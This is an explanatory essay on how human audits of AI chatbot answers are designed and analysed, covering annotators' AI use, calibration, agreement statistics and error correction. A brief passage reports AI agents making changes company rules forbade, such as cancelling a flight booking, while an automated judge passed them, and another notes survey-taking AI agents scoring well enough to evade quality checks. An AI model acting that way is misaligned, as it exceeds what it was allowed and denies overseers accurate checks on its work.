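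How often annotators use AI to answer questions depends heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025, and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if someone copied a question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on MTurk. Everyone had an approval rating above 98% from earlier work, so the common practice of filtering by approval rating gave little protection. About 41% of the MTurk group also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

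MTurk already had a poor reputation. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* says that it has fallen out of favour because Prolific and CloudResearch offer better quality controls. None of this shows that Stanford's 34 workers cheated in 2023. They had passed a test that the researchers marked individually, whereas Xu and Malkin accepted any American adult with a good approval rating.

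Published estimates of AI assistance in online research range from 0% to 35%, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). Its own study of Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada found that AI-assisted submissions were rare and came mostly from a few workers, and that researchers routinely approved them. If a few workers are responsible for most of the AI-assisted work, removing them solves most of the problem, but an audit with few annotators could lose many of its ratings to one such worker.

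AI agents that complete a whole task without a human still seem uncommon. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and in 1% or less everywhere else, and most of them looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, reports that Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool.

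That is a reason for some caution, and so is a result that Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, mentions in an open letter. When the team ran real AI agents through the survey, the agents scored at or above the human average on nearly every measure of quality. An auditor who checks only the quality of the work would therefore not detect them.

The low rates may not last either. Researchers have explained them partly by the cost of running an agent, which could be more than a survey pays. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) argues that this explanation may be out of date now that free software can complete surveys. CloudResearch had earlier reported finding no such agents, but it has since detected them on its platforms, according to Robinson's post on the company's blog, *The Bots Have Arrived*.

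### What keeps chatbots out

Choosing a better platform made the largest difference in Xu and Malkin's tests. Asking people not to use AI may also help. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 people who were asked, compared with four of the 50 who were not, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

Blocking copy and paste was less successful. On MTurk, suspected AI use fell to about 30%, but 29% of participants gave useless replies, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policies. Looking for people who finished too quickly wouldn't have caught the suspected AI users, who took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for the others. A simple comprehension question was more useful. It was answered correctly by 91% of the others but only 67% of the suspected users, perhaps because they used a chatbot for the written questions and clicked through the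 rest at random.

Most of these methods rely on detecting pasted text, but an annotator in an audit may not need to paste anything into the form. Someone could copy an answer into a chatbot, read its verdict and click "full support". Auditors should record copying as well as pasting. They could also ask annotators to quote the passage that supports each sentence. A chatbot could find the passage too, but the auditor could at least check quickly that it exists and supports the sentence.

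### Age, sex, ethnicity and country

Careful and honest annotators can still give different ratings because of their backgrounds. For DICES, a dataset built to study this, many people from different backgrounds rated the same chatbot conversations for safety. According to a summary by Jafari and colleagues, the raters disagreed substantially, and demographic factors systematically predicted the disagreement.

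Auditors need many ratings of each answer to see whether ratings differ by the annotator's age. If a 25-year-old calls one answer unsafe and a 60-year-old calls another one safe, the reason may be their ages or the answers. Most audits collect one to three ratings per answer, which is too few to tell which it is.

The make-up of the annotator pool can change the result without anyone noticing. Suppose annotators under 30 call 10% of a chatbot's answers unsafe and older annotators call 30% unsafe. A pool with four younger annotators for every older one gives an overall rate of 14%. Reversing the proportions raises the rate to 26%.

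The effect of the annotators' country is even harder to separate from the product's behaviour. In the EBU's audit, each broadcaster's journalists rated the answers their organisation had collected, usually in their own language. If one country's answers scored badly, the assistants might have been worse in that language, or that country's journalists might have been stricter. The BBC, CBC, Deutsche Welle and NPR all collected answers in English, so they could have rated some of each other's answers to find out.

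### Averages and separate figures

When groups of annotators disagree, auditors can average their ratings or report each group's separately.

The argument for averaging is partly practical. A company usually has to choose one way for its product to behave, and buyers want a figure they can compare with other products. Averaging also reduces the effect of individual mistakes and moods. If the annotators don't resemble the product's users, the auditor can weight each group by its share of those users.

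An average can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the annotators and calls 60% of the answers about it harmful, while everyone else calls 10% of them harmful. The average is 12.5%, and hiring more annotators in the same proportions won't change it. Giving the two groups equal weight raises it to 35%, which matches neither group's rate. Jafari and colleagues similarly object to averaging experts' scores, because averaging psychiatrist A's 4 and psychiatrist C's 2 gives a 3, which neither would defend.

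Reporting a separate figure for each group requires far more annotators. If 60% of a group's annotators call an answer harmful, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points with ten annotators and about 10 with a hundred. At Stanford's rate of $1.00 a rating, a hundred annotators for each of 100 answers would cost $10,000 per group. Members of the same group can also disagree, as the three psychiatrists did, and a figure for "women" or "doctors" is an average that can hide this.

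Averaging is usually better for questions of fact, such as whether a page supports a sentence, because most disagreement on them comes from mistakes. The case for separate figures is much stronger for questions about harm or offence, especially when the people a product might harm are a small part of the pool. Auditors who can't afford enough annotators to report separate figures can still publish the individual ratings, as Jafari and colleagues did, so that others can look for patterns lost in the average.

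## Training annotators and measuring their agreement

Auditors want an answer to get the same rating whoever judges it. They train annotators to apply the rubric with the same strictness, which researchers call calibration. They can then check how well the training worked by having several people judge the same answers. Liu and colleagues did both at Stanford. The broadcasters put a lot of effort into training and checking but published no measure of agreement.

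### Stanford's qualifying test

Liu and colleagues wrote five pages of guidelines for their paid qualifying test. They reviewed each applicant's judgements of the five sample answers, gave individual feedback on misunderstandings, and admitted only those who clearly understood the task. Throughout the main round, they answered annotators' questions about awkward cases.

The guidelines rely mostly on examples. "The sky is blue" needs a source, and so does a claim about how many breaths the basketball player LeBron James took in February 2023, even though nobody is likely to find one. "The moon landing was staged" needs a source, but "I believe that the moon landing was staged" doesn't, because it only describes the speaker's belief. Annotators also had to read each sentence in context. "Yes, it is wrong" is unclear on its own, but it makes a clear claim in reply to a question about exaggerating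 in a letter of recommendation.

Annotators rated a citation's support as full, partial or none. They could also report that the page wouldn't open, that it both supported and contradicted the sentence, or that the sentence was too unclear to judge. Without these options, they would have had to guess, and their guesses would have differed. Anyone who chose full or partial support had to paste in the shortest passage that justified the choice, unless the support came from something like an image. If two annotators disagreed, the researchers could look at the passage.

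In the step where annotators unticked sentences that needed no source, the guidelines told them not to worry if they rarely unticked any. This advice may have made them less careful. It was accurate, since nearly all sentences did need a source, but an annotator who left every box ticked without reading would have looked much like a careful one.

A qualifying test also selects people who interpret the rules the way the researchers do. High agreement among them is good evidence that similarly trained people would reach the same ratings, but weaker evidence that ordinary readers would.

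### Briefings for 271 journalists

The broadcasters couldn't coach every annotator individually, so the central team gave all 22 organisations written and video briefings, definitions of each criterion, and examples of the difference between "some issues" and "significant issues". Coordinators at each broadcaster then briefed their own journalists. Research specialists had already reviewed the wording of the questions.

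The EBU describes no practice round in which journalists from different countries rated the same answers. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) describes a practice round in which three annotators separately scored the same five conversations with a voice assistant. The annotators then met with a moderator, discussed their disagreements one criterion at a time and agreed on how to read the rubric. After that, they scored the full set of 209 recordings in random order.

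The three annotators left the rubric's wording unchanged and recorded their joint decisions only in informal notes, so a newcomer with just the rubric might have scored differently. To check for this problem in *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, two people who hadn't helped develop the guidelines rated 30 random cases. Their agreement was 0.9 on one score and 0.78 on the other, where 1 is perfect.

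### Checks on "significant" ratings

After the journalists had finished, teams at each broadcaster checked that every "significant" rating had clear evidence and the correct classification, and that journalists had logged sourcing issues correctly. They compared similar cases and, where necessary, consulted the original journalist and the central team. The central team then reviewed the data itself. The EBU describes no equivalent check of answers that journalists had rated as having no issues.

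Checking only the answers flagged as having a significant issue can make the measured rate too low. Suppose 450 of 1,000 answers have such an issue. Journalists catch 405 of these, miss 45 and wrongly flag 55 sound answers, so they flag 460 in total. If checkers remove the 55 false alarms but don't look for the 45 missed issues, the total falls to 405. The checked figure of 40.5% is further from the true 45% than the unchecked 46%, even though every correction was right.

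The broadcasters' checks therefore probably lowered their headline figure, if they changed it at all. That is some reassurance to anyone who suspects news organisations of exaggerating their competitors' faults. But the checkers worked for the same broadcasters as the journalists, so they may have accepted doubtful faults.

Auditors can avoid the imbalance by also rechecking a random sample of the clean ratings. The broadcasters had about 1,490 answers without a significant issue, and rechecking 200 of them would have given a rough estimate of how many faults the journalists had missed. Auditors can also use such a sample to correct the published figure.

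### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is percentage agreement:

- Percentage agreement = pairs of matching ratings ÷ all pairs of ratings of the same item

It is easy to understand, but annotators who guess will also agree some of the time. If two people answer yes or no by tossing a coin, they will agree on about half the items. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators who rate the same items, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

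- Kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the product of the two annotators' shares of "yes" ratings plus the product of their shares of "no" ratings. If both say yes half the time, expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If they actually agree on 80% of items, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

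Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

- Alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some skip items, and it can treat a large disagreement as worse than a small one. The broadcasters could have scored "no issues" as 0, "some issues" as 1 and "significant issues" as 2, then squared the differences. A pair of journalists who chose "no issues" and "significant issues" would then add four times as much disagreement as a pair who chose "some issues" and "significant issues". If the average squared difference between ratings of the same item were 0.3, and pairing all the ratings at random gave 1.0, alpha would be 0.7.

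All these figures are estimates from a sample, and auditors should say how rough they are. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), for example, gives an alpha of 0.72 for experts' judgements of political neutrality, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 0.83. Researchers often describe kappa values with labels such as "moderate" or "substantial", but *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) points out that the cut-offs aren't universally accepted.

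### Stanford's agreement table

Liu and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 250 randomly chosen answers. They reported percentage agreement and an F1 score that compares individual ratings with the majority rating.

| Judgement | Pairs of ratings that agreed | F1 against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer fluent? | 88.5% | 94.1 |
| Is the answer useful? | 86.4% | 93.1 |
| Does the sentence need a source? | 94.6% | 97.3 |
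| Does the citation support the sentence? | 82.0% | 91.0 |
| Do several citations together fully support it? | 82.2% | 91.1 |

The F1 column adds almost no evidence beyond the percentage agreement. When three people answer yes or no, either all three agree or one is outnumbered, so the share of ratings that match the majority is always halfway between the percentage agreement and 100%. The row with 82.2% agreement has an F1 score of 91.1%, which is exactly halfway, and the other rows are within 0.2 points of their own halfway values.

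The last row also implies that one annotator disagreed with the other two on about 27% of the sentences. In the main round, most answers had only one annotator, so a majority vote could not correct that annotator's mistakes.

For fluency and usefulness, the researchers merged the five-point scale into "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" before they calculated agreement, so a 4 and a 5 counted as the same rating. But the four products' average usefulness scores ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62, and the differences between them probably depended heavily on whether annotators chose 4 or 5. The agreement figures in the table don't measure whether annotators agreed on that choice. This weakens the finding that answers with worse citations seemed more useful, though averaging over more than a thousand answers reduces much of the effect of individual inconsistency.

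### When almost every rating is "yes"

The highest figure in the table, 94.6%, is the hardest to interpret. Nearly every sentence needed a source, so two annotators who marked almost every sentence that way would have agreed most of the time without reading carefully. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, but it depends on how often each annotator said yes. Liu and colleagues did not report those rates, so the 95% and 97% used below are illustrative.

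| For every 1,000 sentences | Both say yes to 95% | Both say yes to 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that each annotator unticks | 50 | 30 |
| Sentences that both untick | 23 | 3 |
| Observed agreement | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Expected agreement | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.07 |

At 95%, expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.946 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095 = 0.43. At 97%, the same calculation gives a kappa of 0.07. The second row of the table shows why kappa drops. When one annotator unticks a sentence, the other also unticks it nearly half the time at 95% but only one time in ten at 97%, so the two hardly agree on which sentences to untick.

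The 82.0% agreement on whether a citation supports its sentence could therefore be the better result. If, hypothetically, annotators chose full support for 75% of citations, partial support for 10% and no support for 15%, kappa would be 0.56.

A low kappa on the first judgement would have had little effect on Stanford's headline figure, because so few sentences were in dispute. If 515 of 1,000 sentences have full support, recall is 51.5%. An annotator who wrongly unticked 30 unsupported sentences would raise it only to 53.1% (515 of 970). Agreement on whether citations support sentences affects the result far more.

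### Does kappa punish good annotators?

Many researchers think kappa understates agreement when one answer dominates. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one feature and on all 14 for another, yet the reported kappa was 0.00 for both. Kappa is actually undefined for the second feature, because the formula divides zero by zero when both raters give every item the same score. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for annotators who gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

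The statistician Kilem Gwet objected that kappa calculates expected agreement as if annotators had made all their ratings at random. Careful annotators may say yes to 95% of sentences because yes is the correct answer for that many. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) contrasts this objection with a reply from Kraemer and colleagues, who argue that any measure of reliability will work poorly when the items are nearly all alike.

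If almost every sentence in a sample needs a source, even careful annotators can get a low kappa. But such a sample also contains little evidence that they could recognise a sentence that doesn't need one.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, uses the same formula as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. For yes-or-no ratings, expected agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of "yes". If observed agreement is 0.946 and 95% of ratings are "yes", expected agreement is 0.095 and AC1 is (0.946 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095) = 0.94. If 97% are "yes" and observed agreement stays the same, AC1 is still 0.94, but kappa falls from 0.43 to 0.07.

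Because of this stability, AC1 can be high even when one annotator hasn't read the sentences. Suppose one annotator carefully unticks the boxes for 50 of 1,000 sentences and another leaves every box ticked without reading. They agree 95% of the time, and AC1 is 0.95. Kappa is 0, which is a much better measure here because the second annotator's answers carry no information about the sentences.

Something similar may have happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), where kappa fell to 0.000 on sets in which one annotator gave every item the same answer. The paper treats the high AC1 as evidence of strong reliability. It could be, if nearly all the items deserved that answer, but the agreement figures alone can't show whether the annotator was correct or inattentive.

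*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that AC1 is not simply a repaired version of kappa, because it uses a different model of chance. Auditors should therefore choose a measure before they see the results, or publish several. Publishing the raw counts is even more useful, because readers can calculate any measure from them and see how often annotators agreed on the rare answer. Adding examples of that answer to the set that several people judge also helps. For example, a hundred sentences that need no source would test Stanford's annotators better than thousands that need one.

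### The broadcasters' spread from 26% to 67%

Annotators can also rank answers in roughly the same order while one of them is consistently harsher, and a correlation doesn't count that difference. In the mental-health audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the correlation between doctors' ratings of the same exchange was 0.41, but a measure that also counts differences in strictness gave 0.31.

Some broadcasters may have judged answers much more strictly than others. The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% to 67% across the 23 sets. Each set had only about 118 answers, so some of that spread is due to chance. The last column below gives the estimated typical gap between the highest and lowest sets if every set had the same underlying rate.

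| Significant issues | Overall | Lowest | Highest | Actual spread in points | Spread from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 45% | 26% | 67% | 41 | about 18 |
| Accuracy, including quotes | 20% | 8% | 40% | 32 | about 14 |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% | 37 | about 16 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% | 17% | 16 | about 8 |
| Editorialisation | 6% | 2% | 15% | 13 | about 9 |
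| Context | 14% | 4% | 24% | 20 | about 12 |

Luck can't plausibly explain the whole spread in accuracy or sourcing. That leaves real differences between the answers and differences in strictness.

There is good evidence that the answers themselves differed, because assistants were significantly less likely to leave out links altogether when they answered in English, and counting links requires no judgment. The EBU also suggests that results may depend on how many sources exist in a language and how a broadcaster has set up its website.

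How strictly each newsroom rated the answers probably mattered too. The Dutch broadcasters NOS and NPO objected when ChatGPT described "positive developments" on climate change, because some people might consider the same measures inadequate or harmful. Other newsrooms might have accepted the word "positive". The EBU acknowledges that differences in how organisations applied the rating scale probably contributed to the spread in results, and it warns that the study wasn't designed to compare countries or languages. Without an agreement statistic, nobody can tell how much of the spread came from strictness. A headline saying that assistants were more than twice as bad for one broadcaster as for another would therefore go beyond the evidence.

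The comparison between assistants is much more reliable because each organisation rated roughly equal numbers of answers from all four, so a strict newsroom would have raised all four error rates. Differences in strictness between newsrooms therefore can't easily explain why Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers and Perplexity in 30%.

### A shared set of answers

To measure strictness, the broadcasters would have needed every team to rate some of the same answers. The organisers could have chosen 40 answers to the core questions, ten from each assistant, including some that looked faultless. Translators would have translated these answers and the relevant parts of the cited pages into every team's language. Each team would have divided the 40 among several journalists, so that the newsroom's measured strictness didn't depend on one unusually harsh person, and nobody would have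 discussed the answers until all the ratings were finished.

Suppose team A finds significant issues in 67% of its own answers and 60% of the shared ones, while team B finds them in 26% and 30%. The teams are 41 points apart on their own answers and 30 points apart on the shared ones. Differences in strictness would then account for roughly 30 of the 41 points, leaving about 11 for real differences between the answers.

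The estimate would be rough. If team A flagged nearly everything that team B did, the margin of error on the 30-point gap would be about 16 points with 40 shared answers and about 10 points with 100. But 100 shared answers would require 2,300 extra ratings from the 23 teams, almost as many as in the whole core audit. Forty would require 920, which is more realistic and enough to reveal the largest differences.

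A translator may tidy up a clumsy sentence. The four organisations that worked in English could check for this by rating the original English answers. A journalist in Tbilisi may also know less about a Canadian story than one in Toronto, but the organisers could reduce this problem by choosing international stories. They would probably have to leave out editorialisation, since that criterion covers whether an answer falsely attributes opinions to the journalist's own organisation.

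If teams also practise on shared answers, the organisers should measure agreement on a separate set, because people who have just agreed on how to rate ten answers will naturally agree on those ten.

### Agreement and correctness

Annotators can agree and still be wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives an extreme example with an automated judge. AI agents handled 2,160 customer requests, and a language model judged from the transcripts whether the agents had succeeded. When it judged the same transcripts twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But its verdicts matched a check of what the agents had done to the company's records only 56.2% of the time.

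In 11 conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change the company's rules didn't allow. The automated judge passed at least ten of them. In one, the agent cancelled a flight booking it should have left alone, and the conversation ended politely. Two people who judged agents by how polite they were would also miss this fault, and they would still agree with each other.

Annotators can agree closely with each other and still be wrong. In *GANDR* (2026), a study of AI-written legal answers, two annotators had a nearly perfect weighted kappa of 0.979. Both gave a 5 to every answer that an automated grader had scored 4. The annotators may have been too generous or the grader too harsh, and the kappa doesn't show which.

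Poor working conditions can even raise agreement. James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which may inflate agreement. In a citation audit, annotators who read only the headlines of cited pages might agree more often than those who read the whole text, because headlines contain fewer details to dispute.

Auditors can test whether annotators are correct by planting answers with known faults. For example, they could change one number in a well-supported sentence and count how many annotators still choose "full support". They should also recheck some items that everyone agreed on, since a mistake that all the annotators make doesn't show up as disagreement.

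### Settling disagreements or keeping them

Annotators can often settle a disagreement about facts by discussing it. If one says a page supports a sentence and another says it doesn't, the first can point to the passage. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) audits AI products that search the web at length and write reports. To test the paper's automated evaluator, two annotators independently judged about 8,800 small units, such as single claims, from 20 research sessions. Their kappa was 0.83, and it rose to 1.0 after they discussed every disagreement.

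Only the 0.83 measures how reliably people could make these judgements, because any two annotators who keep talking until they agree will reach 1.0, even if the more senior one wins every argument. Auditors should therefore save the original ratings and publish the agreement from before the discussion. They can also give unresolved cases to a third person who hasn't been told who gave which rating.

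Some disagreements arise because a rule is unclear, for example about whether a link to a copy of an article counts as a link to the publisher. The auditors then need to clarify the rule and apply it to every answer it affects, including those already rated. If they re-rate only the disputed answers, two identical answers could end up with different ratings.

Other disagreements remain even when annotators accept the same facts and read the rule the same way. The psychiatrists who differed over chatbots' disclaimers had discussed the rubric for 90 minutes, and more discussion might only have hidden their different views of good care. James recommends that researchers publish the distribution of ratings as well as an agreement score, and suggests that keeping disagreement on subjective questions may be better than forcing a single answer.

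A single answer can contain both kinds of disagreement. In the BBC's example of the reopened murder investigation, journalists could check the record and agree that ChatGPT had the order of events wrong. They might still disagree about whether the error "could materially mislead the reader", which is a matter of judgement. The auditor should then record that they agreed on the error but were divided on how serious it was.

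The same approach works for a whole audit. Suppose three journalists rate each of 100 answers, and all three find a significant issue in 30, at least two in 45, and at least one in 60. An auditor who publishes only the majority figure of 45% hides that the journalists disagreed on 30 of the answers. Publishing all three figures would let a cautious reader use the 60% and a company dispute the 15 answers that only one journalist flagged.

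## From ratings to a published figure

Auditors usually reduce the annotators' thousands of ratings to a few percentages. How they combine the ratings can change a headline figure by ten percentage points or more.

### Averages over products

Stanford's 51.5% citation recall is the plain average of four products' scores. Without YouChat, which scored only 11.1%, the average is 65.0%. No product scored within seven points of 51.5%, so the average describes none of them well. Excluding YouChat would raise average citation precision only from 74.5% to 78.1%.

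The plain average gives each product a quarter of the weight. Counting every answer equally would give NeevaAI less weight, because it answered fewer queries, and average recall would be about 50.6%. Weighting products by their number of users could make a bigger difference. In a hypothetical case where Bing Chat had 85% of the users and the others had 5% each, the average would be 57.3%. Equal weights suit a comparison of products, but an auditor who wants to know how often users see unsupported sentences needs to weight by use, and outsiders rarely have usage figures.

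The broadcasters' 45% similarly falls to about 34% without Gemini, which gave a quarter of the answers but about 42% of those with a significant issue. Adding a fifth assistant as good as Perplexity would have lowered the 45% to about 42%. Both audits published each product's results, which are more useful than the average to anyone choosing between products.

### Do useful-looking answers have worse citations?

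Liu and colleagues base their claim that more useful-seeming answers have worse citations on a correlation of −0.53 between usefulness and recall, and one of −0.96 between usefulness and precision. (A correlation of −1 would mean that one measure falls in a straight line as the other rises.) Anyone can reproduce both numbers from the four products' averages:

| | Usefulness, out of 5 | Recall | Precision |
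|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

Each correlation therefore rests on four points, although the annotators rated about 5,500 answers. With so few points, strong correlations often arise by chance. Even if two measures were unrelated, four products would show a correlation of at least 0.53, positive or negative, nearly half the time, and one of at least 0.96 about 4% of the time.

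The correlation with recall depends entirely on YouChat. Without it, the correlation across the remaining three products is +0.96, so the products that seemed more useful had better recall. The correlation with precision stays negative whichever product is left out. But it compares products, and the answers within any one product might show the opposite pattern.

The averages for Stanford's twelve question groups show the opposite pattern. Groups whose answers seemed more useful also had better citations, with a correlation of +0.92 for recall and +0.74 for precision. Answers to the Oxford essay questions, for example, seemed the least useful and had the lowest recall. This is probably because easy questions make it easier both to be helpful and to cite well. These figures are also averages, so they don't show how usefulness and citation quality are related among individual answers.

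Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains their result. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased two pages about biological evolution. Its citations were accurate, but it didn't answer the question. YouChat gave a relevant answer with no citations. Copying plausibly explains the difference between those two products. The team also found that products that copied more had higher precision, but that correlation of 0.80 again comes from four data points.

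The audit is reasonable evidence that, in early 2023, the product with the most precise citations seemed the least useful, but not that readers should be more suspicious of a helpful-looking answer. Someone could test the second claim with the published annotations by comparing answers that the same product gave to similar questions.

### Counting any significant issue

The broadcasters' 45% counts answers with a significant issue on at least one criterion, so adding criteria can raise the figure but not lower it. Sourcing alone would have given 31%, and the other four criteria added 14 points.

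Those 14 points depend on how much the faults overlap. The total would have stayed at 31% if all the other faults had occurred in answers that already had a sourcing problem. It would have reached about 77% if no answer had failed on more than one criterion, and about 58% if faults on different criteria had been unrelated. The actual total of 45% suggests that faults tend to occur in the same answers.

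The length of the rubric can therefore matter as much as the quality of the product. Suppose a product fails each criterion 5% of the time, and the failures are unrelated. With five criteria, 23% of its answers will fail at least one. With ten criteria the figure is 40%, and with twenty it is 64%. Annotators' mistakes also add up. If they wrongly find a fault 2% of the time on each of six criteria, about 11% of perfect answers will fail.

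### Answers that share a question

If the broadcasters' 2,709 answers were independent, the margin of error on the 45% would be 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 2,709), or 1.9 points. But the answers come from only 30 questions, with about 90 answers to each. A hard question leads to problems in many of its 90 answers, so those answers contain less information than 90 answers to different questions would.

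Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

- Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the ratings of answers to the same question are. ρ is 0 if those ratings are no more alike than ratings of answers to different questions, and 1 if they are identical. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

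The EBU did not publish ρ. If it is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 89.3 × 0.05 = 5.5, and the margin grows from 1.9 to 4.4 points.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent answers | Margin of error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2,709 | 1.9 |
| 0.03 | 3.7 | 736 | 3.6 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 496 | 4.4 |
| 0.10 | 9.9 | 273 | 5.9 |

Assuming that ρ is 0.05 looks reasonable. The EBU gives the share of answers with significant issues other than sourcing for the six worst and six best questions. Depending on where the other 18 questions fall between them, ρ for those issues is roughly 0.03 to 0.06. It could be different for sourcing issues.

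Answers from the same newsroom are also correlated, and the wide spread between the 23 sets implies a design effect of about the same size. Allowing for both questions and newsrooms gives a margin of nearly 6 points, so the figure could plausibly be from 39% to 51%. That is still a lot of faulty answers, but a later result of 41% would not prove progress.

These margins matter to someone who wants to generalise to other news questions, but they cover only the chance variation that would come from picking 30 questions at random from all those that people ask. The organisers picked stories that many broadcasters had covered, and a margin of error doesn't account for the effect of that choice.

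Comparisons between the assistants are less affected, because all four answered the same questions. A hard question tends to lower all their scores, so much of its effect cancels out when auditors subtract one score from another.

Stanford's answers came from 1,450 questions, with fewer than four answers to each. With the same ρ of 0.05, the margin would grow by only about 7%. However, 34 annotators rated all the answers, about 175 each. If ratings by the same annotator had a ρ of 0.02, the margin would double.

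### More questions or more annotators

An auditor with money for 1,000 ratings could have one person rate each of 1,000 answers, or five people rate each of 200. Rating more answers usually gives a more precise estimate of the overall failure rate, provided the answers come from different questions. Suppose the true failure rate is 45%, and 60% of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between answers and the rest from differences between annotators. The margin of error is then 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 answers and 5.7 with 200.

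Auditors still need some repeat ratings to measure agreement, so Stanford sensibly compromised by collecting one rating for most answers and three for 250.

Recent research recommends far more annotators per item for some purposes. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings based on five datasets, including one of toxic comments and one of unsafe chatbot conversations. They created an artificial model whose answers followed the same pattern as human ratings and another whose answers were slightly distorted, then looked for the fewest human ratings that reliably showed which model was closer to people. On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one scoring method, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

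The best split between items and raters depended on the score used. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise adding items to test whether a model matches the majority vote, and adding raters to capture the range of opinion. They think the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. For an audit, this suggests using one or two annotators per answer for questions of fact, such as whether a page supports a sentence, and many more for questions such as whether a joke is offensive.

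A newer simulation by Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounts for the fact that each person usually rates many items. In the dataset of toxic comments, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept these groups together, the number of ratings needed to tell the two models apart by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For some other scores, it only doubled. Treating ratings by the same person as unrelated had made the results look more certain than they were.

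Auditors can allow for this only if they record who gave each rating, which they can do by giving each rater an anonymous number. A small pilot also helps them plan. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* describes generalizability theory, a method of measuring how much scores vary with the items and with the raters, then working out how many of each a test needs.

### Correcting for annotators' mistakes

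More ratings reduce the effects of chance, but they don't help if annotators consistently miss faults or find faults that aren't there. To correct for those errors, an auditor needs to know the annotators' sensitivity, which is the share of faulty answers they flag, and their specificity, which is the share of sound answers they pass.

Suppose sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.95, and 12 of 1,000 answers have a particular fault. Annotators catch about 11 of the 12. They also wrongly flag 5% of the 988 sound answers, or about 49. They flag about 60 answers in total, so the observed rate is 6%, five times the true rate of 1.2%. About four out of five flags are wrong.

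The correction works backwards from the observed rate:

- True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.85, or about 1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

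The broadcasters published no error rates for their journalists, but the formula shows which of their figures mistakes would affect most. The table uses an assumed sensitivity of 0.90 throughout.

| Observed rate | If specificity is 0.95 | If specificity is 0.97 | If specificity is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (any significant issue) | 47.1% | 48.3% | 49.4% |
| 31% (sourcing) | 30.6% | 32.2% | 33.7% |
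| 14% (context) | 10.6% | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| 6% (opinion presented as fact) | 1.2% | 3.4% | 5.6% |

The 45% barely changes, because missed faults and false alarms roughly cancel out. The 6% could be almost right or five times too high. An audit's figures for rare faults are therefore its least reliable, even though those faults may be the most serious. The broadcasters' rechecks of "significant" ratings were valuable because they should have raised specificity.

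To estimate sensitivity and specificity, auditors need enough of both faulty and sound answers whose correct rating they already know, either because they planted the faults or because experts examined the answers carefully. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating? (2026)* used the formula to correct an automated grader that checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For a film dataset, the estimate of specificity rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero, which is impossible.

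Even a larger set can leave the corrected rate very uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a grader's specificity at 0.968, based on the grader getting 91 of 94 examples right, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.99. With an observed rate of 6%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to nearly 6%.

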